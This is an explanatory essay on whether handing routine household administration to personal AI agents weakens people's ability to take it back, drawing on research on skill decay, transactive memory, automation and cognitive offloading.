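# Whether delegating routine life management erodes the ability to take it back

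## What people hand to a personal agent, and what taking it back requires

A personal agent is AI software that acts for one person across that person's accounts, for example by sending messages, paying bills or making bookings. Large technology companies began offering such agents to the general public in 2026. Someone who uses one for months or years stops doing much of their routine work, and may have to take it up again if the service closes, the price rises or the agent makes an expensive mistake. How well people can do that, and how long they need to regain their earlier ability, is an open question. The agents are too new for long-term studies, so most of the evidence is about calculators, satellite navigation, automated workplaces, and couples in which one partner did the paperwork.

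### What the agents do

Meta launched an agent called Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Users message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. *Introducing Muse* (Meta, 2026) lists sending email, booking travel, filling out forms and negotiating among its tasks, and a lower bill among the results users can expect. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval, which it does before sending an email or buying something.

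OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots. Each Dot works from a separate computer and browser in the cloud and can connect to over 4,000 apps, as Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*. Dots were at first limited to certain paid plans, but on 2 December OpenAI extended them to its Plus plan worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2026) describes them as assistants for "ongoing responsibilities". A Dot can detect an unexpected rise in the internet bill and look for a better deal. It can also find that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

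Those are a company's own examples, and a journalist's trial gives a less polished, though brief, picture. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer had a Dot that declined a radio show's request because it clashed with his schedule and answered questions from his bookkeeper. It also helped fill out a document for an insurance broker by finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

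Google's agent, Gemini Spark, takes on time-consuming jobs. In July, Google extended it to a cheaper US subscription (Sharma, 2026, *More people can now try Gemini Spark as Google broadens access*). By late August, a spoken command could start a job that ran for days across a user's documents (The Next Web, 2026, *Gemini Live gains agentic tasks, voice inbox control and personal intelligence*). In October, Google began integrating Spark into the main Gemini app under the name "Task" (Li, 2026, *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app*). On 17 November, Woodward announced that Tasks in Gemini was free in six countries (2026, *Put Gemini to work for you*).

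Hobbyists can build their own setup with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own hardware or a cheap rented server and then largely leave alone. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes an IT consultant in Bengaluru whose OpenClaw setup summarises the previous day's important email and vacuums chosen rooms on request. He is adding a module that tracks the expiry dates of his groceries, because he kept throwing food away.

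Some people who would like the help still refuse it. The cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz told CBS News that he would love to hand over some of his administrative work but doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email or bank details (*Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, 2026).

Muse, Dots and Spark all date from 2026, so nobody has yet relied on one of them for years. The example from here on is therefore an invented household. A couple and their sixteen-year-old daughter give an agent the bills, the insurance and subscription renewals, the medical appointments and the travel bookings. One parent had done all this for a decade. The agent does it for three years and then stops.

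### Handing over a step and handing over a task

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use something outside their heads, such as a shopping list or a phone alarm, to reduce the mental work a task requires. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a short review in a cognitive science journal, gives calculators, GPS and the internet as examples. According to the review, people generally welcome the lighter load but also worry about what it does to their minds.

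A calculator takes over one step of a task, whereas an agent can take over the whole task. Someone who checks an electricity bill with a calculator still has to open the bill, notice that the total looks high, find the last meter reading, decide which number to subtract from which, and ring the supplier. A traveller with a paper map still has to choose the destination, work out the route and make the turns. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) illustrates the change with email. Older AI tools helped a person word a message, but an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out what the user might want to say and send the answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared a Dot, the company's personal agent, to an engineer or "a chief of staff" (CBS News, *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, 2026). The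 comparison is fair, and it suggests that people who have always had an assistant may be a better guide to the effects of an agent than people who have always had a calculator.

When an agent handles a whole task, the user gets no practice in deciding and checking, which a calculator leaves to the user. The user may not know the task came up. Mistakes also take effect sooner. People can ignore a chatbot's poor recommendation, as The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026) points out, but an agent that misunderstands its user may have spent the money or cancelled the booking before the user realises.

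People differ in how much of the chain they give up, though. Cash and colleagues imagine a student with a maths problem who could have the AI submit the answer, review its solution first, review it and ask for an explanation, or ask only for a hint about how to start. They expect each choice to affect the student differently. If the couple read every renewal before they approve it, they are roughly in the position of the student who reviews the solution, while tapping "approve" without reading is much like letting the AI submit the answer. Research on calculators may therefore understate the effects of heavy agent use, and research on complete delegation may overstate the effects of careful use.

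### Four requirements for taking back control

Taking back control means resuming a delegated task and doing it adequately without the agent. It requires noticing that something is wrong, knowing the current arrangements, having the skill to do the task, and being willing to make the effort. A household can have some of these and lack others.

A skill is a learned ability to do a particular kind of task, and practice maintains it. The couple need the skills to compare two insurance policies, contest a wrong charge and plan a journey with enough time to make a connection.

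They could do well on a test of all that and still be stuck when the agent stops, because they don't know which accounts, contracts, deadlines, passwords and past decisions are in force. Suppose the agent has changed the electricity supplier twice and moved the car insurance to a company the couple have never heard of. They never learned these facts, so a decade of experience before the handover doesn't protect them, but good records do. According to Meta, Muse gives its user an audit trail of everything it has done and plans to do, and Keverenge notes that Dots leaves password changes to the user. An audit trail is less useful if the company has closed the service and nobody saved a copy.

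Skill and records help only once somebody notices a problem. An agent that stops with an error message is easy to deal with. One that stops without a message may go unnoticed until a letter arrives about a lapsed policy, and one that keeps running but pays a bill twice may also go unnoticed. The parent who used to pay the bills knew roughly how much each one should be and when it was due. After three years, that parent has only old figures to compare with, and the rest of the family have none.

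Taking the work back also requires willingness, which is easy to overlook because it isn't an ability. The couple may be able to get three quotes for car insurance but accept the renewal price anyway, because for three years the job took them no effort. They may also sign up for another agent. That would get the bills paid, but the couple wouldn't have taken back control, and someone would still have to tell the new agent what the arrangements are.

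Tests of how well people do a task once help is removed mostly measure skill, because the experimenter provides the materials, tells people there is a task to do and often pays them to attempt it. Nobody does this for people at home, so a good score is weak evidence that a household would cope, while a bad score is a fairly strong sign that it would struggle.

### Skills and basic cognitive abilities

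People often worry that AI will make them worse at thinking in general, not just at tasks like handling insurance quotes. Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. They define skills as learned behaviours that rely on relevant knowledge and serve to accomplish a task effectively, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. They define basic cognitive abilities as general mental capacities that many skills draw on, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention.

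They expect offloading to harm skills, because people acquire and keep skills through practice. They are more hopeful about the underlying abilities because of research on cognitive training. People who practise a memory or attention task get better at it, but they rarely improve at other tasks, as they should if their underlying capacity had grown. A review they cite concluded that the small changes from training come mainly from people using their mental resources more efficiently, not from having more of them. If weeks of deliberate exercise barely change these abilities, a lack of exercise may not change them much either.

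The inference is reasonable, but training studies test only whether an ability can be raised, and one that is hard to raise may still be possible to lower. Cash and colleagues point out that schooling appears to go with modest changes in basic abilities, and they leave open what years of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do. They claim that these abilities are less likely to suffer, or likely to suffer less.

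This is mostly good news for the household, since three years without paying a bill should not shorten the parents' attention spans. But how reassuring it is to lose "only the skills you offload" depends on how many skills that is. People use a calculator for arithmetic, while the family in the example handed the agent a large part of its administration at once. Most of that work involves tasks such as reading a contract closely or keeping track of deadlines.

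### Decay, non-acquisition and a brief dip

When people do badly after losing help with a task, there are at least three possible explanations, which studies often fail to distinguish. Skill decay is the loss of a skill through disuse. Non-acquisition means the person never learned the skill, because something or someone else always did the task. In a brief dip, the skill is intact, but the person performs poorly for a short time while getting used to working alone. The table shows the pattern of results that each would produce in someone who had delegated a task.

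| | Before delegating | Just after the help ends | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Competent | Worse | Recovers with practice |
| Non-acquisition | Not competent | Not competent | Learns as a beginner does |
| Brief dip | Competent | Worse | Recovers quickly, with little or no practice |

Two studies that Cash and colleagues discuss show why it matters whether a skill was lost or never acquired. In one, high-school students learned a new mathematical concept. Students with an AI tool that would solve the practice problems for them did better on those problems than students without AI, but worse on a later test without AI. This was non-acquisition rather than decay, because the concept was new to them.

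The other study concerned doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients. Over the next three months they had the tool for only some examinations, and in those without it the rate fell by about a fifth, to 22.4%. Cash and colleagues say this suggests that the tool may have led to skill decay. These doctors did have a skill to lose, but the figures fit a brief dip equally well, since the doctors were moving between assisted and unassisted work and the comparison includes no later period when they had settled back into working alone. It also can't rule out other changes between the two periods, such as in the mix of patients.

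The parent who once did the household's paperwork is at risk of decay and perhaps a dip. The daughter, now nineteen, never learned to do it, which makes hers a case of non-acquisition. She may well do worse than her parent on the day the agent stops, but she has no lost skill to recover and needs to be taught.

### A study that would answer the question

A convincing study would recruit adults who manage their own household administration, and some who never have, and begin with a baseline test. Participants might look for an error in a bill, choose between two insurance policies and plan a trip within a budget. To cover the other requirements, the researchers would also ask them to list their accounts and renewal dates, and check whether they noticed an overcharge without being told to look for one.

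Next, the researchers would randomly assign half the participants to hand their administration to an agent and half to carry on as before. Assignment has to be random because people who choose to delegate may already be worse at paperwork, or care less about it, than people who don't. The delegation would need to last at least a year, since many renewals happen only once a year. Then the researchers would remove the agent, test everyone within a day or two, and test them again some weeks later.

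A study would need a baseline test to distinguish lost ability from missed learning. Suppose people who delegate and people who don't both score 70 out of 100 at the start. If the delegators score 60 after a year and the others still score 70, the delegators have got worse, through decay or a dip. If the delegators still score 70 and the others have risen to 80, the gap is also ten points, but the delegators have missed a year of learning rather than lost ability.

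The later retest distinguishes a temporary dip from a lasting loss, though one retest may not be enough. Someone who is back at 70 after six weeks could have recovered in two days or relearned the job over the full six weeks. Several tests in the first two weeks would show which. Since each test is also practice, different participants should take them on different days. The weeks after removal would also show whether people took up the work again unprompted, which is the best available measure of willingness.

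Cash and colleagues' list of open questions for the field includes how years of offloading affect people and whether those who start out more skilled lose less. A trial of this kind could address both if it ran long enough. The hardest part might be keeping a comparison group from using an agent for a year or more while Google and Meta offer them one for free.

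## Theories of how unused skills and knowledge fade

Until somebody runs such a trial, we have to rely on theory to predict what will happen in households. Psychologists have studied forgetting for more than a century, and by the early 1980s specialists in automation were worrying about operators who watched machines do their old jobs. In all their theories, people get worse at what they stop doing, but the theories differ on what people lose, which affects how hard it is to get back.

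### Memories that are out of reach but quick to relearn

The simplest theory is that memories fade when people don't use them. Edward Thorndike proposed this "law of disuse" in 1914, and it fits most people's impression of forgetting. According to the encyclopedia article *Interference and Forgetting*, John McGeoch refuted it in 1932. How much people forget depends on what they do in the meantime, especially how similar that activity is to what they are trying to remember. Memories that seem lost also come back in the right circumstances, which they couldn't do if they had decayed.

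In their 1992 "new theory of disuse", Robert and Elizabeth Bjork accepted that unused memories become hard to recall but offered a different explanation, in which each memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how well a person has learned something and how closely it connects with everything else they know. Retrieval strength is how easily it currently comes to mind. In *Implications of a New Theory of Disuse*, Lang, Craske and Bjork (1999) write that the chance of recalling something depends only on its retrieval strength, which can fall until recall is impossible. They add that storage strength never falls, and that when it is high, retrieval strength drops more slowly during disuse and rises faster once the person studies or uses the material again.

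The Bjork Lab at the University of California, Los Angeles, uses addresses to illustrate the difference between how easily people can recall something and how well they have learned it. People who have lived somewhere for years know the address well and recall it at once. They can also easily recall the address of a friend they visited for the first time earlier that day, but they will probably forget it within a few days because they never learned it well. They may be unable to recall the address of their childhood home, yet they would relearn it much faster than a new one. Psychologists use the term "relearning savings" for the time saved when people learn something again rather than for the first time.

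A parent who ran the household's paperwork for a decade should retain that knowledge as an adult retains a childhood address, even if it is hard to recall. If the Bjorks are right, a poor performance on the first day without the agent would understate how much the parent still knows. This applies only to what the parent once learned, so it excludes the contracts the agent signed.

Forgetting can even make the next round of practice more useful. Bjork (2016), in *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning*, describes an experiment with Ted Allen in which people saw three words and then repeated numbers aloud for several seconds. When tested, they recalled 32% of the word sets after hard numbers and 45% after easy ones. On other trials, people saw the words a second time instead of taking that test, and had to recall them later. On those trials, recall was higher after hard numbers (77%) than after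 easy ones (70%). Extending this result from seconds to years is a big step, but by the same logic, the first few bills the parent pays after a three-year gap should teach more than the last few before the handover did.

The Bjorks also held that people lose access to a memory because they learn and use other things, not because time passes. Matuschak (2023), in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition*, points out that their 1992 chapter gives no data for this claim, although McGeoch's objections to Thorndike are consistent with it. If it is true, a parent who delegates the bills for three years and learns nothing new about them could remember the old routine better than someone who spent those years switching suppliers, though that routine would still involve the old supplier. Lang and colleagues note that older memories also tend to become easier to recall relative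 to newer competing ones as time passes, so a parent who once glanced at a message about the new electricity contract may later remember only the previous one.

The theory has two weaknesses when applied to household management. First, it predicts the direction of change but not how many months a skill takes to fade. Bjork says it is "not a process model", since several mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Second, researchers can't observe storage strength. They infer it from how people relearn, so the claim that it never falls is difficult to test. Slow relearning could mean that the memory weakened or that it was never strong.

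### Losing the practice that emergencies require

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants where designers automate the routine work and keep a human operator for the abnormal situations they couldn't work out how to automate. The operator used to learn by running the plant and now mostly watches it. Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual after losing the daily practice that maintained it.

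An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only monitored for a long time may be a beginner again. Such an operator also struggles to interpret the results, because a strange reading could come from a fault in the plant or a clumsy adjustment. The parent would have the same trouble with an electricity bill that looks too high, because the supplier may have made an error or the parent may have misread a kind of tariff that didn't exist three years ago.

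Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act without that preparation. The household equivalent is knowing the current arrangements. A family rarely has to act within minutes, so it has more time to look things up than a chemical plant operator. But it can take the family much longer to build a complete picture, because some contracts come up only once a year.

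Watching the machine is a poor substitute for running it. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as the couple can approve a payment without noticing the amount. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it, as an agent would if it kept moving savings into the current account to cover a rising bill. This is a reason to want agents to "fail obviously", as Bainbridge wanted automatic systems in plants to do.

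Plant operators in 1983 had learned their work by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations of operators wouldn't have. The parent and the daughter differ in the same way. Bainbridge also suggested the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely step in. Similarly, a better household agent leaves its users with less practice.

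*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument supported by other people's studies, and it does not measure how far operators' skills declined. It also assumes an employer who can schedule training, whereas nobody schedules it for a family.

### Why people may not notice

Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that people who keep doing a task with AI help are less likely to notice that they are getting worse at it. When a surgeon's AI-assisted operations go well, for example, nothing prompts the surgeon to ask how they would have gone without the assistant. Someone who has given up a task altogether, such as a parent who no longer pays any bills, is more likely to realise that they are out of practice.

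A couple who read the agent's comparison of three insurance quotes and pick one get some practice at choosing, but none at finding the insurers, filling in the forms or noticing that one policy leaves out water damage. They may still come away thinking they could have produced the comparison themselves. Staying involved in this way may therefore preserve more skill than approving the renewal unread, but also lead the couple to overestimate their skill by more.

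Macnamara and colleagues suggest that AI help also gives learners an illusion of understanding. The daughter might well believe she can plan a trip because she has seen the agent plan several. Macnamara and colleagues expect AI to cause more skill decay than older automation did, because it takes over more of the thinking. In earlier research on disuse, mentally demanding skills faded more than mainly physical ones, and household administration is almost entirely mental work.

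All this was theory in 2024, when they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills. The claim about awareness would be easy to test by asking people to predict their unaided scores, then comparing those predictions with how they score without the AI.

### When somebody else holds the knowledge

Decay can't explain everything a household stands to lose, because much of its knowledge was never held by one person. The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied how couples share the work of remembering. His *Transactive Memory* (1987) uses the title term for a division of knowledge in which each party remembers who knows what instead of knowing everything. For example, someone may not know when the car needs its inspection but know that their partner does.

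According to *Transactive memory systems scale for couples*, the arrangement gives both partners access to more information for less effort. *Ageing Together*, on long-married couples, explains that partners share the work of taking in, storing and retrieving information, and can avoid much duplication because each becomes the expert on certain things. However, when only one partner knows something, the couple has no backup for that knowledge.

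If one partner disappears, the theory predicts a different kind of loss from decay. The other partner loses access to whole subjects at once and keeps the rest. The remaining partner never learned those subjects, so there are no relearning savings, only a memory of who knew them. That partner may also lose some of what both knew. *Being one of us* describes close couples who can recall together what neither can recall alone, so some of a person's own memories may depend on the other's prompting.

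A personal agent fits this description fairly well. After three years, the parents may remember nothing about the car insurance except that the agent deals with it. Two differences from a marriage make the work easier to take back. Users can export an agent's records if they do it in time, whereas much of what a spouse knows was never written down. And a couple who deliberately handed over a list of jobs know which subjects to catch up on.

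### Formal models of relying on AI

Two papers from 2026 put ideas like these into equations. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, simulated 1,000 people with six skills each, scored from 0 to 1. When a simulated person does a task alone, every skill that the task uses goes up according to this rule:

new skill = old skill + 0.05 × (1 − old skill) × the task's demand for that skill

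The factor in brackets slows learning as skill approaches its maximum. When the person uses AI, 0.05 becomes 0.00105, so they learn about a fiftieth as much from each task. Repeated reliance on AI also reduces skill, at a rate the researchers set to 0.002, 0.003 or 0.004.

Di Santi and Florida compared simulated people who used AI for every task, for half of them or for none. Those who always used it ended up with minimal skill, those who never did kept the most, and the mixed group came in between. These results follow from the model's rules, under which people learn little with AI and lose skill by relying on it. They acknowledge this, explaining that they chose the rates and aimed to check whether certain measures can tell the three groups apart.

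One of those measures would suit a study of households. The Human Cognitive Drift Rate is the change in unaided performance between two tests, divided by the time between them:

drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) / time between tests

A negative drift means the person is getting worse, but the measure can miss skill that has already been lost. In one set of simulation runs, the people who delegated everything had an average drift of −0.0004, with a standard deviation of 0.0039. This is practically zero, probably because Di Santi and Florida measured drift near the end, when these people had hardly any skill left to lose. A family first tested after years with an agent could also show almost no drift, even if it had already lost most of its skill.

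Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, modelled broad abilities instead of particular skills. X is fluid intelligence, the ability to reason in new situations, and Y is crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skills people build up through experience. Without AI, they change as follows:

dX/dt = μx + βx·X + γxy·Y

dY/dt = μy + βy·Y + γyx·X

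Here dX/dt is the speed at which X changes. The μ terms are constant inputs. The β terms are negative and slow each ability's growth as that ability rises, while the γ terms let each ability support the other. A third variable, Z, is machine capability. As Z rises relative to human ability, it shifts the β and γ terms along an S-shaped curve, up to a limit, ω. Each of the four terms has its own ω, which can be positive or negative, so AI can strengthen or weaken any of the links.

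Depending on those limits, both abilities rise, both fall, or one rises while the other falls. The model can also produce a tipping point, which is a mathematical version of the worry that people won't be able to get their abilities back. If AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge enough, the stable level where people would otherwise settle disappears, and both abilities move away from where it was. As the tipping point approaches, people take longer to recover from small setbacks.

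How likely it is depends on the values of ω, and Jolakoski and colleagues tried a range of these rather than estimating them from data. They set the human part of the model to reproduce an illustrative path of ageing, in which fluid intelligence falls from 100 at age 20 to 88 at age 60 while crystallised intelligence rises from 100 to 105. Fitting the model would require a record of people's cognition over several years of sustained AI use, and they know of no such record. The model also mostly concerns the broad abilities that Cash and colleagues expect to hold up better than skills, so it is of little use for judging whether the parent can still contest a bill.

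### A worked example with invented numbers

A much simpler equation shows how far the answer depends on one unknown rate. It is only an illustration, and its numbers don't come from any study. Let S be a person's skill at household administration, from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of the tasks they still do by hand. Then:

dS/dt = a·p·(1 − S) − d·S

The first part is learning, which happens at rate a and only on tasks done by hand. The second part is decay, at rate d. Skill stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at:

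S = a·p / (a·p + d)

Suppose a is 0.2 a month and d is 0.02 a month. The skill of someone who does everything by hand (p = 1) settles at 0.2/0.22, or 0.91. The skill of someone who does a tenth of the tasks by hand (p = 0.1) settles at 0.02/0.04, or 0.5, which is more than half the level with full practice. The skill of someone who does nothing by hand (p = 0) falls toward zero, halving about every 35 months. After three years of leaving every task to the agent, the parent's skill would have fallen from 0.91 to 0.44.

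In the next table, a stays at 0.2 and only d changes. The last column is for a person who did everything themselves before delegating all of it.

| Decay rate d, per month | Skill if all tasks are done by hand | Skill if a tenth are | Time to halve if none are | Skill after three years of doing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 139 months | 0.81 |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 35 months | 0.44 |
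| 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 9 months | 0.04 |

At the slowest decay rate, the parent could take over again with little trouble, but at the fastest, a decade of experience would be almost useless after three years. The decay rate, d, also affects how much practice to recommend. To keep skill at 0.8, a person would have to do 10% of the tasks by hand if d is 0.005 and 40% if it is 0.02. If d is 0.08, even doing all of them wouldn't be enough.

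The equation is also cruder than the theories. It is essentially Thorndike's law, since without practice the loss depends only on time. It has no term for storage strength, so a parent who has dropped to 0.44 improves as fast as a beginner who has climbed to 0.44. The Bjorks would expect the parent to improve faster, so the equation underestimates how quickly the parent would recover. In other respects it is too optimistic, because it leaves out the contracts the parent never saw and the errors nobody noticed.

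Better equations wouldn't supply the missing decay rates, and measurements are scarce even in medicine, where hospitals count results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, that of doctors looking for bowel growths. Treating the fall in their detection rate as three months of pure decay gives a d of about 0.08, the worst row of the table. If that decay continued for three years, these experienced doctors would find growths in fewer than 2% of patients, which is hard to believe. Theory doesn't offer even a rough value of d for comparing insurance policies, contesting a charge or planning a journey.

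## Laboratory experiments on memory and reminders

Most laboratory experiments last an hour or less, so they can't supply the missing decay rates. They are better at showing what people fail to learn while they expect help. This failure to learn could be most of the problem for a household whose agent has been signing contracts.

The parent may not know the name of the new car insurer because they never tried to remember it. A more serious possibility is that the parent's ability to remember has declined, so that they would forget the name even after studying it.

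People who do badly on material they studied while expecting help may not have stored it, so their results don't establish a loss of capacity. To show such a loss, researchers would have to tell people that the help has gone, give them something new to learn, and find that they learn it less well than people who never had help.

### Information people expect to look up

The best-known experiments come from a 2011 paper in *Science* by Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, the psychologist who proposed transactive memory. When people expected to have future access to information, they recalled less of it and more about where to find it. In another of the paper's four experiments, people answered hard or easy trivia questions and then named the colour in which words appeared. After hard questions, they were especially slow to name the colour of words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a sign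 that people who don't know an answer automatically think of the internet.

Later studies have not reproduced that second result. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) reports that a large replication project with 234 people did not find it. Sparrow objected that the project had shown each word several times and had changed a number-memory task that people did at the same time. Hesselmann corrected both points, tested 117 people and analysed 89 of them. The data were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one. Hesselmann also found that the original paper based its main result on four selected words without explaining the choice.

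Neither replication repeated the recall experiments, but other laboratories have produced similar results with a different method. In the usual procedure, which Dupre and Ball (2026) describe in *Let it go*, people study a list of words and write each one on a sheet of paper that they expect to use in the test. When the researchers withhold the sheet, these people recall fewer words than people who knew from the start they would have no sheet.

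Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, found that lower effort partly explains why people recall less when they expect to have their list. Participants chose how long to study, and those who expected to have the list changed their study time and strategies. But much of the difference in recall remained after Kelly and Risko controlled for effort, so expecting help may impair recall even when people study as hard as everyone else.

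*Consequences of cognitive offloading* (Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff, 2021) reports three experiments, each with 172 people, that measured the trade-off between speed and memory. In the first, people used a tablet to copy arrangements of 12 pictures, such as kitchenware and clothing. They could see only the original or their copy at one time, but could switch between them as often as they liked. Someone who looks back after every few pictures is using the screen in place of memory. For half the participants, the original took two seconds to open, which discouraged looking back.

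| Average per arrangement of 12 pictures | Original opened at once | Two-second delay |
|---|---|---|
| Times people opened the original | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Time to finish, without the delays | 49 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Pictures later put in the right place from memory | 5.9 | 7.1 |

The people with instant access worked faster and made no more errors, but did worse on a surprise memory test. The effect on memory was fairly small, with the delay accounting for about 4% of the variation in test scores (a partial eta squared of 0.04).

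In the second experiment, which used eight pictures, the researchers warned half the participants about the memory test. Among people with instant access, those who weren't warned put 4.2 pictures in the right place and those who were warned put 5.2, about as many as unwarned people who had the delay. In the third experiment, some people had to look back as much as possible, and those who knew about the test could still make up almost all of the loss. The couple are like the unwarned participants, since nobody has told them that they will one day need to know who supplies their electricity.

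All three memory tests concerned pictures that people had handled while help was available, so they measured what people had stored. The first experiment also included a small check on capacity, with everyone taking two working memory tests between the copying and the surprise test. The groups scored almost the same (3.8 and 3.9 on one, 4.8 and 4.7 on the other). Grinschgl and colleagues used these tests to check that the groups were comparable, but because people took them after about a quarter of an hour of copying, the scores also suggest that those who had relied more on the screen could hold as much in mind as the others.

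### Learning more by saving a file

Not having to remember one thing may help people learn another. In three experiments reported in *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, Stone and Storm found that saving one computer file helped people remember the contents of the next. The usual explanation, which *The Gist of It* also gives, is that people no longer need to keep the saved material in mind. If so, a parent who stops tracking renewal dates could have more attention for a child's exam or a new job.

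The benefit doesn't always appear. Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, asked 152 students to email the researchers 48 hours later, at 7 p.m. Some set a reminder, some scheduled the email to go out automatically, and the rest relied on memory. Everyone then watched a three-minute news video. Two days later, those who had scheduled the email recalled no more of the video than the others. Remembering to send one email may have taken too little effort for scheduling it to help.

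### Remembering to do things

Prospective memory is the ability to remember to do something later, such as paying a bill on the 28th. In *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) cite diary studies in which 50–70% of everyday memory failures were failures of prospective memory. Calendars support this ability, and an agent that pays the bill itself removes the need for it.

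A simple online task has become a standard way to study how people use reminders. *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) introduced it in four experiments with 1,196 people. Participants drag ten numbered circles to the bottom edge of a box in order. Before starting, they are told to make an exception, such as dragging circle 3 to the top edge instead. They can keep this in mind while they move circles 1 and 2, or they can set a reminder by immediately moving circle 3 close to the top edge, much as someone might leave a parcel by the front door.

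The delay is only a few seconds, much shorter than the wait before an insurance renewal, but people's scores weakly predicted whether they would remember to visit a web page for a small bonus up to a week later. The scores predicted this better than more traditional tests of prospective memory did.

Reminders work very well in such tasks. In one experiment by Gilbert and colleagues, people forgot roughly 45% of the instructions when they relied on memory and roughly 5% when they used reminders.

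Even so, people use reminders more than they should if they want the best score. To show this, the researchers made reminders cost points. Suppose someone remembers 55% of instructions unaided and all of them with reminders. Each instruction they carry out earns 10 points without reminders, and fewer with them. Reminders are worth using when:

points with reminders × accuracy with reminders > 10 × accuracy without

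For this person the right-hand side is 5.5, so they should use reminders if doing so earns 6 points each time and rely on memory if it earns 5. The researchers calculate this threshold separately for each participant, so using reminders to make up for a poor memory doesn't count as a bias. Several studies have found that people tend to choose reminders even when the points they earn are below their own threshold.

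One reason people rely on reminders is that they underestimate their memory. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, found that, among 363 people, those with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, however good their memory was. Gilbert and colleagues also changed people's confidence by giving them easier practice or more encouraging feedback. This didn't affect how much they remembered, but the more confident they became, the less they relied on reminders.

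Another reason is that remembering takes effort. When Sachdeva and Gilbert paid people according to their performance, the bias shrank but didn't disappear. A third reason is habit. Scarampi and Gilbert (2020) first made people use either reminders or their own memory, then let them choose. People tended to stay with the method they had been using.

The bias may be sensible at home, where a reminder takes a few seconds to set and a missed renewal can cost hundreds of pounds. But habit and low confidence also affect whether a household is willing to take back control. A parent whose memory has not declined might sign up for another agent because using one has become a habit after three years with the first, or because they no longer trust themselves to remember the bills.

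For older people, using too little help may be a bigger risk than using too much. Gilbert and colleagues describe a study in which adults aged 65 to 84 remembered fewer instructions than younger adults, overestimated their own memory, and still did worse than the younger group even with the option to set reminders.

### A scheduled email as a very simple agent

Silva and colleagues' experiment comes closest to what an agent does, because a scheduled email needs nothing further from the sender, whereas a reminder still leaves people to act themselves.

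| | Scheduled email | Reminder | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email sent on time | 92% | 84% | 37% |
| Average confidence beforehand, out of 100 | 93 | 89 | 65 |
| Times people thought of the task in two days | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.8 |

The students who relied on memory reported thinking about the email roughly twice as often as those who had scheduled it, but most still didn't send it on time. They had also been too confident, unlike the typical participant in the circle task. The researchers counted an email as on time only if it arrived within 15 minutes of 7 p.m., so some who missed that window may have remembered later in the evening.

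People automate tasks mostly so that they can think about them less, but this also gives them fewer chances to notice a failure. In Silva and colleagues' study, students who scheduled emails were almost certain that these would go out on time, but four of the 51 didn't, possibly because of scheduling or system errors. The researchers didn't test whether these students were any worse at remembering their next task unaided.

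### Taking the reminders away

Dupre and Ball did withdraw reminders, in an experiment with 320 students. The students learned pairs of words, such as "dune" and "manor", and then sorted strings of letters into words and non-words. Whenever "dune" came up, they had to press the space bar and type "manor". In the first session, two of the three groups always had the pairs on the screen as reminders. Before the second session, which used new pairs, the researchers told one of these groups that it would definitely get reminders and the other that there was a 50% chance of them. The third group never had any. Half of the students who expected reminders then didn't get them.

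While they waited for the words to come up, about 15% of students who were sure of their reminders said at random checks that they were thinking about the pairs, compared with about 40% of students without reminders. Those who were sure of their reminders also reported concentrating more on the sorting task.

Students who were certain they would get reminders but didn't get them responded correctly to 15% of the target words, compared with 29% for students who had never had reminders. Dupre and Ball call the evidence for this difference equivocal, because the data were less than three times as likely if there was a real difference as if there was none. Students who had expected a 50% chance of reminders scored 21%, which was not reliably different from either group. If the pattern is real, slightly unreliable help may leave people better prepared than perfect help, because they keep some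 of the information in their heads.

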